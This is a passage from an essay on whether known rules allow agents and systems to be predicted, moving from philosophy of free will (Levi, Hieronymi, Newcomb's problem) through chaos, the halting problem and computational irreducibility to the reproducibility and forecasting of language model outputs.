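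MacKay's critics could still grant that people can often defy a forecast once they hear it. This ability is not a mark of agency, because the box has it too. The box consists of two lights and a few wires, has no goals, and doesn't represent either colour as better than the other. It defeats every announced forecast. If its maker swaps the wires so that it flashes whatever colour someone announces, it will confirm every announced forecast instead, without having gained or lost any agency.

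Agency doesn't require defeating predictions either, as List's drink order showed. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher Amanda Askell considers the more cautious claim that even full information about a free agent and her situation will not always be enough to predict her, even though she doesn't decide at random. A contrary person who hears every forecast fits this description. But the box is just as hard to predict under the same conditions, so this person's case gives us no reason to think that freedom defeats the forecaster.

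People, unlike the box, can be selective about which predictions they follow. Rummens and Cuypers call this "take-it-or-leave-it control". Most of us go along with a forecast of our behaviour if we have no objection to the behaviour, and resist if we discover a reason to, for example that the forecaster is using her knowledge to manipulate us. Suppose a waiter tells List that he is going to order tonic water. List will probably order it anyway. If he then learns that the restaurant has trained its waiters to say this because tonic water is its most profitable drink, he may ask for tap water.

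By the definition used here, this sensitivity to reasons is what counts towards agency, and it makes List easier to predict for anyone who knows what he has found out and what he cares about. Rummens and Cuypers stress that the mechanism behind it could be fully deterministic. They also suggest that this kind of control is an essential part of free agency, but they call this a conjecture.

### Predicting your own choice

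A prediction reaches the person it is about most directly when she makes it herself. Some philosophers think that she can't predict a choice while she is making it. Isaac Levi defends this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), and Wolfgang Spohn argued for something similar thirty years earlier. The weak form is that someone choosing between several options can't be certain which she will take, because she has to treat each one as a serious possibility. The strong form is that she shouldn't even assign probabilities to them.

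The strong form sounds odd, since people say things like "I'll probably go" all the time. One argument for it, which Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, sets out and disputes, starts from the idea that your probability for an event shows in the bets you would accept on it. Suppose Ana is choosing between the cinema and the theatre, and the cinema is worth 10 euros more to her. A friend offers her two bets on her going to the theatre:

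| Price of the bet | Payment if she goes to the theatre | Net gain | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 20 | takes the bet and goes to the theatre |
| 20 | 25 | 5 | refuses the bet and goes to the cinema |

Her willingness to bet depends on whether the net gain is more than 10 euros, not on the probability that she goes to the theatre. If it depended on that probability, she should treat both bets alike, because both are fair when the probability is 0.8. The bet changes what she does, although it is supposed to measure how likely she is to go.

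Levi's own argument uses a bet on the option Ana prefers. Suppose the bet pays 100 euros if she goes to the cinema. She can make sure she wins by going, which she wants to do anyway, so the bet is worth taking at any price below 100. If the highest price she would pay measures her probability, she must be certain that she will go to the cinema. By the weak thesis, the theatre is then not an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options anyone ever had would be the best ones, and a theory of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi gives up the probabilities. He claims only that they would be useless to Ana in deciding, not that it would be contradictory for her to have them.

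Rabinowicz replies that Ana might be willing to take the bet and go to the cinema, but unwilling to take the bet considered on its own. If she has any doubt that she will go, she risks paying nearly 100 euros and getting nothing back. Levi answers that this changes the case. By assumption, Ana can simply choose to take the bet and go to the cinema, and if she doubts whether she will go, she is treating her own action as something outside her control.

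Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis. He considers arguments for it based on agency, betting, decision theory and the worry that rational choice would have no role, and finds none of them convincing. He also points out that the usual rules for combining and revising probabilities assume that a rational person has no gaps in her probabilities, but if Levi is right, a gap opens every time she makes up her mind. Vavova, in a commentary on Hájek, reports that he also thinks the thesis has absurd consequences. It would be strange if Ana was 90 per cent sure this morning that she would go to the cinema, lost that opinion when she sat down to think about it, and got it back when a phone call interrupted her.

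The betting argument seems to me the weakest argument for the thesis, because a measurement can fail even when there is something to measure. A hot thermometer warms a cup of water, but the water had a temperature before the thermometer went in. Likewise, the friend's bets may show only that betting is a bad way to find out what Ana expects of herself.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a draft for the Aristotelian Society, argues against even the weak thesis. She separates the question whether you *will* do something from the question whether *to* do it. Evidence bears on the first and reasons for acting bear on the second. You can believe that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or decide to lose it because someone has paid you. Either way you expect to lose, but you came to expect it in different ways. Predicting is therefore never the same as deciding.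 In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. However firmly you believe them, you won't walk intentionally unless you also decide to.

Other philosophers have concluded from this that you must put the prediction out of your mind while you decide. Hieronymi disagrees, and her best example involves trust. Your closest friend is sure that you will adopt a certain child, and you believe her because she knows you well. But you haven't made this momentous decision yet, because you don't yet see the reasons as she expects you to. As you gradually come to see them that way, you don't need to forget her prediction. If anything, you become more confident that she was right.

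She argues that the opposing view rests on confusing certainty about an outcome with being unable to affect it. Suppose a genetic condition gives you a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness, and nothing you do can change that. The outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide about it. With the adoption, you are certain of the outcome only because you are certain how you will decide, so it would be absurd to conclude that you needn't decide.

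A follower of Levi could object that trust in a friend may fall short of the certainty in Levi's weak thesis, which is a belief so complete that you no longer treat the alternative as a serious possibility. But Hieronymi's distinction also holds for that stronger belief. Refusing to adopt remains an option as long as you would refuse if you decided to, even if you are certain that you won't decide to. Levi's problem arises because he removes an option from the list once the chooser is sure she won't take it. If the list contains everything she could do by deciding to do it, a theory of rational choice still has plenty of options to rule out.

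Predicting your own later choices is often useful. Hieronymi discusses Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in philosophy, who ought to write a review but knows he will put it off. He does better to decline the invitation than to accept it and rely on his resolve. Levi needn't object, because his thesis covers only the choice a person is making now. But Hieronymi sees a problem in the professor having to plan around his own future decision as though somebody else were going to make it. He can't rely on himself to do what he now thinks best. This is a weakness in his agency, and it would be there even if he had never predicted the delay.

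Ismael reaches a similar view from the other direction, by treating a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction. A computer asked "What answer is about to appear on your screen?" will be correct whatever it displays. Someone who asks herself what she is going to decide is in the same position, because whatever answer she settles on is her decision. She can't be wrong about the decision, although she may fail to carry it out. Since any answer would come true if she settled on it, she can't use evidence to find the true one and has to choose by what she prefers. For everyone else, her decision is an ordinary fact about the future, and they may have excellent evidence about it.

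### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the accurate prediction comes before the choice, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You have two boxes in front of you, a transparent one with $1,000 in it and a closed one. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

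Suppose she is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make. People who take only the closed box then receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000. This difference seems a strong reason to take only the closed box. The argument for taking both is that the money is already there or it isn't, and either way you get $1,000 more. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. Levi thinks the puzzle is not a proper decision problem, because the figures that make the two arguments conflict require you to assign probabilities to your own options.

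Most people who consider the problem, however, still think they have to decide what to do, despite the predictor's success. Both sides offer reasons for a choice, and neither suggests waiting to see what the predictor has foreseen. If she is as good as the story says, she succeeds because she can foresee how you will respond to those reasons.

Her success does depend on your not seeing inside the closed box. If both boxes were transparent, you could resolve to take both if you saw the million and only the empty one if you didn't. Taking only the empty box would lose you $1,000, but she couldn't make a correct prediction. If she expected you to take one box, she would put the million in it and you would take both. If she expected you to take both, she would leave it empty and you would take only that one. You would be doing what Ismael's box does with its two lights, but unlike the box, you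 would have a reason, even if it were only the wish to prove her wrong.

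## Why known deterministic rules may still give no forecast

Ismael's box makes a forecast fail only if someone feeds the forecast into it. Suppose the forecaster keeps her forecast to herself, the system is deterministic, and she has all its rules. According to premise 1, she should then be able to compute what the system will do. She may still fail because she can't measure the starting state precisely enough, because no general method answers her question, or because the quickest method takes as much work as the system itself does.

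### Errors that double

Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, multiply it by 1 − *x*, and multiply the result by four:

*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*)

Repeating the same step on each answer gives the next one. Nothing in this rule is random. The table shows the results for two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
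| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

Someone who measured the starting value as 0.301 when it was 0.300 would forecast the first few steps fairly well, but the forecast would be useless by step 10.

When the rule replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), each step multiplies a small error by the size of 4 − 8*x*, which is nearly 4 when *x* is close to 0 or 1 and nearly 0 when *x* is close to one half. Writing *x* as sin²(πθ) gives the average factor. Because 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ) = sin²(2πθ), each step doubles θ, along with any error in it. Only the part of θ after the point matters, and in binary each doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so the first digit after the point drops out. A forecaster who knows θ to ten decimal places has about 33 binary digits, all of which have dropped out after 33 steps. By then an error of one part in ten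 billion has grown to 2³³ / 10¹⁰, or 0.86, which is most of the range.

A measurement a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because the error doubles on average at each step and 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Rounding limits the forecast even when the start is known to be exactly 0.3. The next three values are 0.84, 0.5376 and 0.99434496. The number of decimal places doubles at each step, so the exact value after 33 steps has more than eight billion of them. An ordinary computer keeps only about 16 digits, and the resulting rounding error grows just as a measurement error would, ruining the calculation after about 50 steps.

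Like the card counter, the forecaster can still predict long-run frequencies well while knowing very little about individual outcomes. From almost any start, *x* is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time and above 0.9 equally often, but between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6 per cent of the time. One exception is a start of exactly 0.75, from which *x* never moves.

Mathematicians call this kind of behaviour chaos. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across it in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that showed one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while but later bore no resemblance to it. Meteorologists generally put the limit for detailed forecasts of real weather at about two weeks, although it is easy to predict months ahead that Munich will be warmer in July than in January.

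Premise 1 is about a predictor with complete inputs, so chaos doesn't quite refute it. But for a chaotic system, complete inputs would have infinitely many digits, which nobody can measure or store.

### Questions that no general method answers

Computer programs avoid the problem of measurement, since anyone can copy a program and its input exactly. Consider a simple program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every one of these numbers is such a sum. If he was right, the program never stops, but for more than 250 years nobody could say whether he was. Running the program settles the question only if it stops.

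The halting problem asks for a general method that takes any program and any input and works out whether the program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there isn't one. The usual version of the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that a program H always gives the correct answer.
2. Use H to build another program, D. Given the text of any program, D uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's answer is "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H's answer is "it runs for ever", D stops.
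3. Now give D its own text. If H's answer is "it stops", D runs for ever, and if the answer is "it runs for ever", D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

D behaves like a counterpredictive device, except that it computes the forecast itself, using its own copy of H. For each method, the proof constructs a program that the method predicts wrongly. Another method may predict that program correctly, so the proof doesn't identify a program that nobody can predict.

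Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this to decisions. He defines a "decider" as anything that takes in a problem, processes it and gives an answer, and he treats deciders as programs that answer yes or no or never reach an answer. Turing's proof implies that no general method can work out, for every decider and every problem, whether an answer will come and what it will be. Even if some mistakes are tolerated, any given method must fail in some share of cases, although better methods can make that share smaller and smaller. Lloyd adds that the result also holds for deciders that use random numbers or quantum effects.

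Real decisions have deadlines, however. In Lloyd's example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point has to fight. If silence at the deadline counts as "no", anyone can find out what a decider will answer by running a copy of it until the deadline. Lloyd therefore asks how long a general method must take, and he adapts a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Imagine a list of all the deciders that answer within the time limit, with their answers to a numbered list of problems. It might begin like this:

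| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |

We can now build a contrary decider that forecasts the answer in bold type for each problem and gives the opposite, so its answers begin "no, yes, no". It differs from Decider 1 on Problem 1, from Decider 2 on Problem 2, and from every other decider on the list in the same way. It therefore can't be on the list, so it must sometimes need more time than the limit allows. It only makes a forecast and reverses it, and the reversal takes almost no time, so the forecasting must sometimes take longer than the limit.

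Lloyd's proof shows that a method for predicting all deciders must sometimes take longer than they do. This is narrower than his conclusion that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance has to put in at least as much effort as the decider, and that it is more efficient to be yourself than to simulate yourself. A method designed for one decider may be very quick. For example, Lloyd and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for years, and she always knew what he would order. He studied the menu at length and felt that anything was possible, but he ordered the half plate of chile rellenos every time.

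The theorem also concerns the number of steps in a calculation, not how many seconds they take. A forecaster whose computer takes a thousand steps in the time the decider takes one can take more steps than the decider and still finish first. Lloyd himself describes a computer that simulates your brain faster than your brain works and presents you with your carefully considered decision before you have reached it. He finds the prospect demoralising, but his theorem doesn't rule it out.

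Turing's result depends on unlimited memory as well as unlimited time. A machine with 300 bits of memory and no further input has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, somebody could therefore solve the halting problem for a real machine by watching it for long enough. But 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could ever carry out this method.

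### Rules without a shortcut

Some processes are easy to predict because a formula gives a later state without computing every step in between. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Under rule 128, a cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. A block of 101 black cells therefore loses one cell from each end at every step. We can calculate that it will have 101 − 60 = 41 cells after 30 steps without running the automaton.

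Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour, and otherwise it takes the opposite colour. From a single black cell, the first six rows are:

```
.....#.....
....###....
...##..#...
..##.####..
.##..#...#.
##.####.###
```

The left edge soon becomes regular, but much of the rest continues to look random. To find the middle cell of the millionth row by following the rule, we would have to fill in about a million million cells. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), stresses that the rule produces such complexity without any randomness from outside. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method of finding its outcome is much shorter than running it.

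Forecasting the automaton may take as many steps as running it. There is no initial measurement error for chaos to amplify, since every cell is exactly black or white and we know the first row perfectly. The halting problem is not the obstacle either, because anyone who computes each row in turn will get the millionth row right. A forecaster can still get the answer first if her computer is faster than the automaton, just as weather services finish simulating tomorrow's weather before tomorrow arrives.

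Irreducibility is hard to prove. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Wolfram based his hypothesis that most of the complex automata are irreducible on numerical experiments, and that they knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. With a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the halting problem applies to it. Wolfram frames this as the question of whether a pattern will eventually die out, settle into repetition or grow forever. One of his examples takes only 36 steps to settle, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every pattern.

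Computational irreducibility also lacks an agreed definition. In *Free Agency and Determinism*, Krumm and Müller (2023) note that Wolfram's book doesn't define it exactly. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed that a sequence is irreducible if every efficient program for its *n*th term essentially has to compute all the earlier terms first. Krumm and Müller think it is unclear how many sequences meet this condition.

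Another objection is that forecasters seldom need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a simpler automaton that reproduces the large-scale behaviour of each of the 256 rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. But if we divide its row into blocks of three and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, with one step for every three steps of the original. Anyone can therefore predict by subtraction how a large black region will shrink, even if there is no shortcut for predicting the small-scale pattern around it.

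Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 110. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so if we count only blocks with that pattern as black, every block is white after the start. This correctly forecasts an irreducible system, but they admit that the forecast is trivial. They failed with the other 16 rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether the cause was their limited computing power or something deeper.

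The path of a single air molecule in a room becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, according to *Prediction* (2010). Yet the pressure, volume and temperature of the air obey a simple law. That law doesn't help anyone predict where a particular molecule will be in a minute, so Sornette (2025) goes too far in *Mastering Uncertainty* when he concludes from such cases that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the right variables. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude more modestly that irreducible systems can be predictable if we ask only for coarse information. Lloyd's wife made a coarse prediction of this kind. She knew what he would order, but not how long he would look at the menu or what he would think about while he did.

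### Apparent freedom and actual freedom

Wolfram thinks irreducibility explains free will. He suspects that a brain follows definite laws but carries out an irreducible computation, so that no reasonable law gives its outcome. In practice, he writes, our main criterion for calling a system free is that we can't readily predict it. If we could, that would show its behaviour was determined and so not free. Although he defends free will, he therefore accepts premise 2, the step from prediction to lack of freedom. His defence is that the prediction isn't available.

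The same reasoning applies to things that plainly choose nothing. A cellular automaton has no goals and doesn't represent anything, though Wolfram says the behaviour of one he pictures seems to show "an analog of free will". The weather makes no choices either, yet nobody can say in May whether it will rain in Munich on a given afternoon in July. If better satellites extended the forecast by a day, the weather would still have no agency. Like the deck of cards in blackjack, the automaton and the weather are hard to predict without being agents, whether the cause is chaos, an undecidable question or the lack of a shortcut.

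The logician Selmer Bringsjord made a related objection to Wolfram, which Krumm and Müller quote. He called Wolfram's explanation "epistemologically correct" but "metaphysically wrong". It may explain why people seem free to observers who can't predict them, but people can seem free without being free. Bringsjord also claims that Wolfram never even hints that our decisions really are free. That isn't quite fair, since Wolfram writes that rule-following humans can show free will "in a meaningful way", but this statement doesn't establish that people who seem free are free.

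In Lloyd's "Turing test" for free will, a decider asks itself four questions: whether it is a decider, whether a computer could simulate its reasoning, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably *believe* that they have free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system has what it needs to pass, but he doesn't take this to show that it is conscious. He leaves readers to decide whether his theorems justify a central feature of free will, as a compatibilist could hold, or explain an illusion, as an incompatibilist could.

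### John the cook

Krumm and Müller use a story to introduce a computational idea that bears on whether agents are free. The story assumes that physics is deterministic and that a computer can simulate it perfectly. John Smith is a talented and emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Other mornings he thinks of his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. One night, researchers scan his flat down to the last particle, including John himself. They lock the scan in a safe with a powerful computer, which simulates everything that will happen in the flat. In the morning John makes the omelette, and the computer's result is the same.

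The researchers tell John that his feelings this morning had no influence on his choice, since the result in the safe depended only on the state of his flat the night before. In an earlier version of the story, in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), the researchers say this in two situations. If the computer finishes before breakfast, they can show witnesses a genuine forecast. If it finishes later, they invite John to the laboratory and open the safe in front of him. Krumm and Müller argue that we should draw the same conclusion about John's freedom in both situations. The safe kept the simulation separate from John's morning, so how long the computer took makes no difference.

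This is a strong argument against basing freedom on irreducibility or on Lloyd's time limit, since both concern how quickly somebody can get the answer. Krumm and Müller ask instead what the computer had to do to get it. They think John would be right to worry if it could predict the omelette by a drastic shortcut or by a method unrelated to his thoughts. But perhaps every successful simulation has to contain something that corresponds to his memory of his wife. In that case, we can identify John with the structures in his brain that are relevant to the decision, rather than the matter they are made of. The safe then contained another representation of John, and the decision came from him in both places. Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood.

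They conjecture that it is common. A universal computer is one that can run any program if it receives the program's text. Textbook designs do this by imitating the program one step at a time, so their memory passes through a copy of each of its states. The conjecture is that for a large class of programs, *every* universal computer has to do this on most inputs, however slowly it works. Krumm and Müller have not proved it, and much of their paper is about the difficulty of even stating it precisely:

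- **Wasteful programs.** A program might spend years looking for an enormous prime number and then print nothing. A universal computer can recognise this program and print nothing immediately. The conjecture therefore has to leave such programs out, and nobody has said exactly which ones.
- **The clock.** To check whether a computer contains copies of a program's states, we need a way of reading them from its memory. If any method of reading is allowed, a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 and so on will pass for a simulation of every program. The reader can look at the count, run the program for that many steps and report the state, so the reader does all the work.
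- **Encryption.** If we allow only simple methods of reading, we exclude too much. A computer could imitate a program faithfully but encrypt every part of the memory that it isn't using at the moment. The copies would be there, but no simple reader could find them.

Finally, they propose that the method of reading must preserve structure, so that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the computer. This rules out the clock, but they have no general definition of "similar" and leave that to future work.

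Even a proof would leave two questions about agency. The first is whether John should worry about a shortcut. Suppose one pupil works out 7 × 8 by adding eights and another looks it up in a table. The second pupil's shortcut doesn't show that the first didn't add. Similarly, John's memory of his wife led to the omelette in his kitchen, whatever led to the result in the safe. The same goes for List's friends, who forecast his order without reproducing much of what goes on in his head. The second question is whether sourcehood would distinguish John from things that aren't agents. A conjecture about a large class of programs might well cover a simulation of a thunderstorm, which has no thoughts to copy. This doesn't refute Krumm and Müller, who say they are studying only one aspect of free agency and set deliberation aside, but it means sourcehood could at most be one condition among several.

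### Does difficulty make an agent?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes a much bolder claim, that unpredictability is part of what it is to be autonomous. Azadi's definition of an autonomous system has three conditions. The system has internal states that don't depend only on its present input, it generates actions from those states, and it can both read from its surroundings and write to them. The argument then runs as follows:

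1. An autonomous system that can pursue arbitrary goals must be able to run any program, because it can use its surroundings as unlimited memory.
2. The halting problem therefore applies to it, and at least one question about its future behaviour is undecidable.
3. Where such a question is undecidable, the system's behaviour from some starting states is computationally irreducible.

The argument depends mostly on the phrase "arbitrary goals" in its first step. A heating controller with a timer and a record of recent temperatures seems to satisfy all three conditions in the definition, yet it has few enough states for an engineer to list them all. Only the extra requirement that it can pursue any goal excludes it, and that requirement would probably exclude people too. Azadi's central theorem then omits the phrase and is stated for autonomous systems in general. Azadi also acknowledges that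 the framework often assumes unlimited resources, which no animal or machine has.

The conclusion would be weak even without these gaps. We may be able to forecast very well what a system will do tomorrow when a question about what it will ever do is undecidable. Also, if autonomy implies undecidability, it doesn't follow that an undecidable system is autonomous. Rule 110, for example, can run any program but has no goals. Azadi in effect concedes this by denying that artificial intelligence can have genuine agency. An ordinary computer with enough memory can also run any program, so this denial has to rest on something other than the theorems, and Azadi adds conditions drawn from biology.

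In the September 2026 preprint *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, Clech argues in the opposite direction, imagining an agent whose actions all follow from a fixed internal policy that takes an enormous amount of time to evaluate. Nobody can forecast the agent in practice, but the policy and the earlier state still determine every action. Clech would say that the state of John's flat the night before likewise determines his breakfast, even though a simulation has to copy his thoughts to predict it. Clech doesn't think chance would help either, because an action selected by a coin toss is no more the agent's own than the marionette's movements were.

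Clech holds agents to an incompatibilist standard, on which an action is fully the agent's own only if the complete prior state of things did not force it. Compatibilists reject that standard, and Clech grants that a determined agent who responds to reasons can be free in their sense. But they can accept the point about computation, because the speed of a computer in a safe makes no difference to John's freedom to choose, whether or not determinism threatens it.

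## Trained AI models: known weights, uncertain behaviour

A language model is a trained model, meaning its behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted on data rather than from rules written by hand. Nobody could really scan John's flat down to the last particle, but anyone with a language model's weights and a large enough disk can make a perfect copy of it. Some developers publish their weights as a free download, as Meta does for its Llama models. Others keep their weights private but have the complete set themselves.

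A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its architecture specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers used in them. A small model such as Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights. The calculation produces a probability for every token that could come next. A separate part of the program, the sampler, picks a token and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. Developers usually also know how the weights got their values. They start with random numbers, run the model on enormous amounts of text, and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. They then train the model further to favour the kinds of answers they want.

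Premise 1 therefore looks truer of a language model than of any person. Someone with the weights, the prompt and the sampler's settings has all the rules and inputs and can compute the output.

She has no short description of the model from which she could work out its response to a new prompt. The blackjack dealer's rule fits into one sentence and covers hands that nobody has ever dealt. No single weight in a language model corresponds to a rule like "refuse to write insults", so she has to run the model to find out how it responds to a prompt. If she runs a copy today, she can correctly say what the model will write tomorrow in reply to the same prompt, much as the computer in the safe anticipated John's omelette. But her first run produces that reply rather than forecasting it, and she can't learn from it what the model would have written if the prompt had been one sentence longer.

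There may be a shorter way to describe what a trained model does than listing all its calculations. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a tiny network added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network represented numbers as rotations around a circle, so anyone who knows this can work out its answers by hand. Nobody has a comparable account of a whole language model, but that doesn't prove that language models are computationally irreducible.

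### Sampling and rounding

A model often gives different replies to the same prompt, partly because developers want it to. A setting called the temperature controls how the sampler uses the model's probabilities to pick each token. If one token is *r* times as probable as another, at temperature *T* the sampler is *r*^(1/*T*) times as likely to pick it. At a temperature of 1, the sampler follows the model's probabilities exactly. As the temperature approaches 0, the sampler almost always picks the most probable token.

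The blog post *Aside* describes what this did to a model with 20 billion weights. At one point the model gave "a" a probability of 0.2948 and "some" a probability of 0.2925. At a temperature of 0.0098, by the formula above, the sampler would choose "a" about 69 per cent of the time and "some" about 31 per cent. The blogger kept the sampler's random numbers the same and raised the temperature from 0.0098022 to 0.0098084. This was just enough to change "a" to "some", and the wording soon diverged, though the themes stayed much the same.

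The sampler computes its random numbers from a starting number called the seed. Someone who has the seed can reproduce every choice. Without it, they can still calculate the exact probabilities for the next token, whereas a goalkeeper has to estimate a kicker's probabilities from past penalties. A developer can also remove the uncertainty from sampling by setting the temperature to zero.

In practice, replies often vary even at temperature zero. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

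*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, shows that the order of addition changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the fastest order for a batch of that size. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had thought the order varied because graphics chips do many sums at once and the parts finish in an unpredictable order, but when the same chip repeats the same large multiplication a thousand times, the results are identical to the last digit.

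The process is deterministic from the server's side, since the same set of requests always gives the same results. A user can still get different results from the same input, because the results also depend on other requests that she has no way of finding out about. Complete inputs in the sense of premise 1 would have to include how busy the server was.

To see how much difference this makes, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a test with a smaller model, this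 fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

Unlike errors in a chaotic system, most of these rounding errors have no visible effect, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But when two tokens are nearly tied, an error can change which one is chosen, and the effect is large because every later token depends on that choice. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

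Other engineers soon took up the company's method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. Gond and colleagues found that in this mode, when one request out of eleven needed a reproducible answer, all eleven had to use the slower method, and the server's output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. They propose generating text at full speed and then rechecking it in blocks of fixed size. If a token fails the check, the program goes back to the last one that passed. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

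These modes do not always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and a rival program, vLLM, by checking whether the model's scores for the next token matched to the last bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores nearly always matched in all but one of the four set-ups. With Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, every set-up failed some comparisons of every kind. In one set-up, scores matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of 90 comparisons where the server read the same prompt in pieces of different sizes. Qin and colleagues then built their own server program, with a computer-checked proof that the same prompt and sampler settings always give the same scores. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons, on seven models.

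Engineers can therefore make a language model always give the same output for the same input, as long as they keep the hardware and software the same. Qin and colleagues point out that their definition doesn't require the output to be correct. Repeatability also doesn't help anyone foresee the output. A developer who has removed all chance from her model can be sure that it will repeat its answer to a question and still have no idea what that answer will be.

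### Prompts nobody has written yet

Under Premise 1, the predictor knows the system's inputs, but a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know what its users will write. She can't test every possible input. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are 200,000²⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁶, sequences of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

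Prediction becomes harder when the model works as an agent in the engineer's sense, a program that carries out a task by searching the web, running code or sending messages. Each action affects the model's next input. If it opens a web page, that input depends on the page's current contents. Predicting the twentieth step requires predicting the previous nineteen and their results.

A developer can change a model's weights by training it further, so a forecast for the old version may fail for the new one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training a model to follow instructions can change its performance substantially without any increase in the computing power used for its original training.

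### Average loss and particular skills

Developers can still forecast a good deal about a model before they train it. They are best at forecasting its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. To calculate the loss, they take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a test document, then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities.

Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow. The usual formula, known as a scaling law, is:

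*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is a floor that no amount of either can lower, because text is never completely predictable. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the other constants from several hundred training runs, getting *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 7 billion weights and 140 billion tokens, the formula gives:

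- 1.69 + 0.18 + 0.31 = 2.18

With ten times as many weights and ten times as much data, it gives:

- 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93

The smaller model gives the right token a probability of about 11 per cent on average (a geometric mean), and the larger one about 14 per cent. A later replication revised the constants, but researchers still use a formula of this form.

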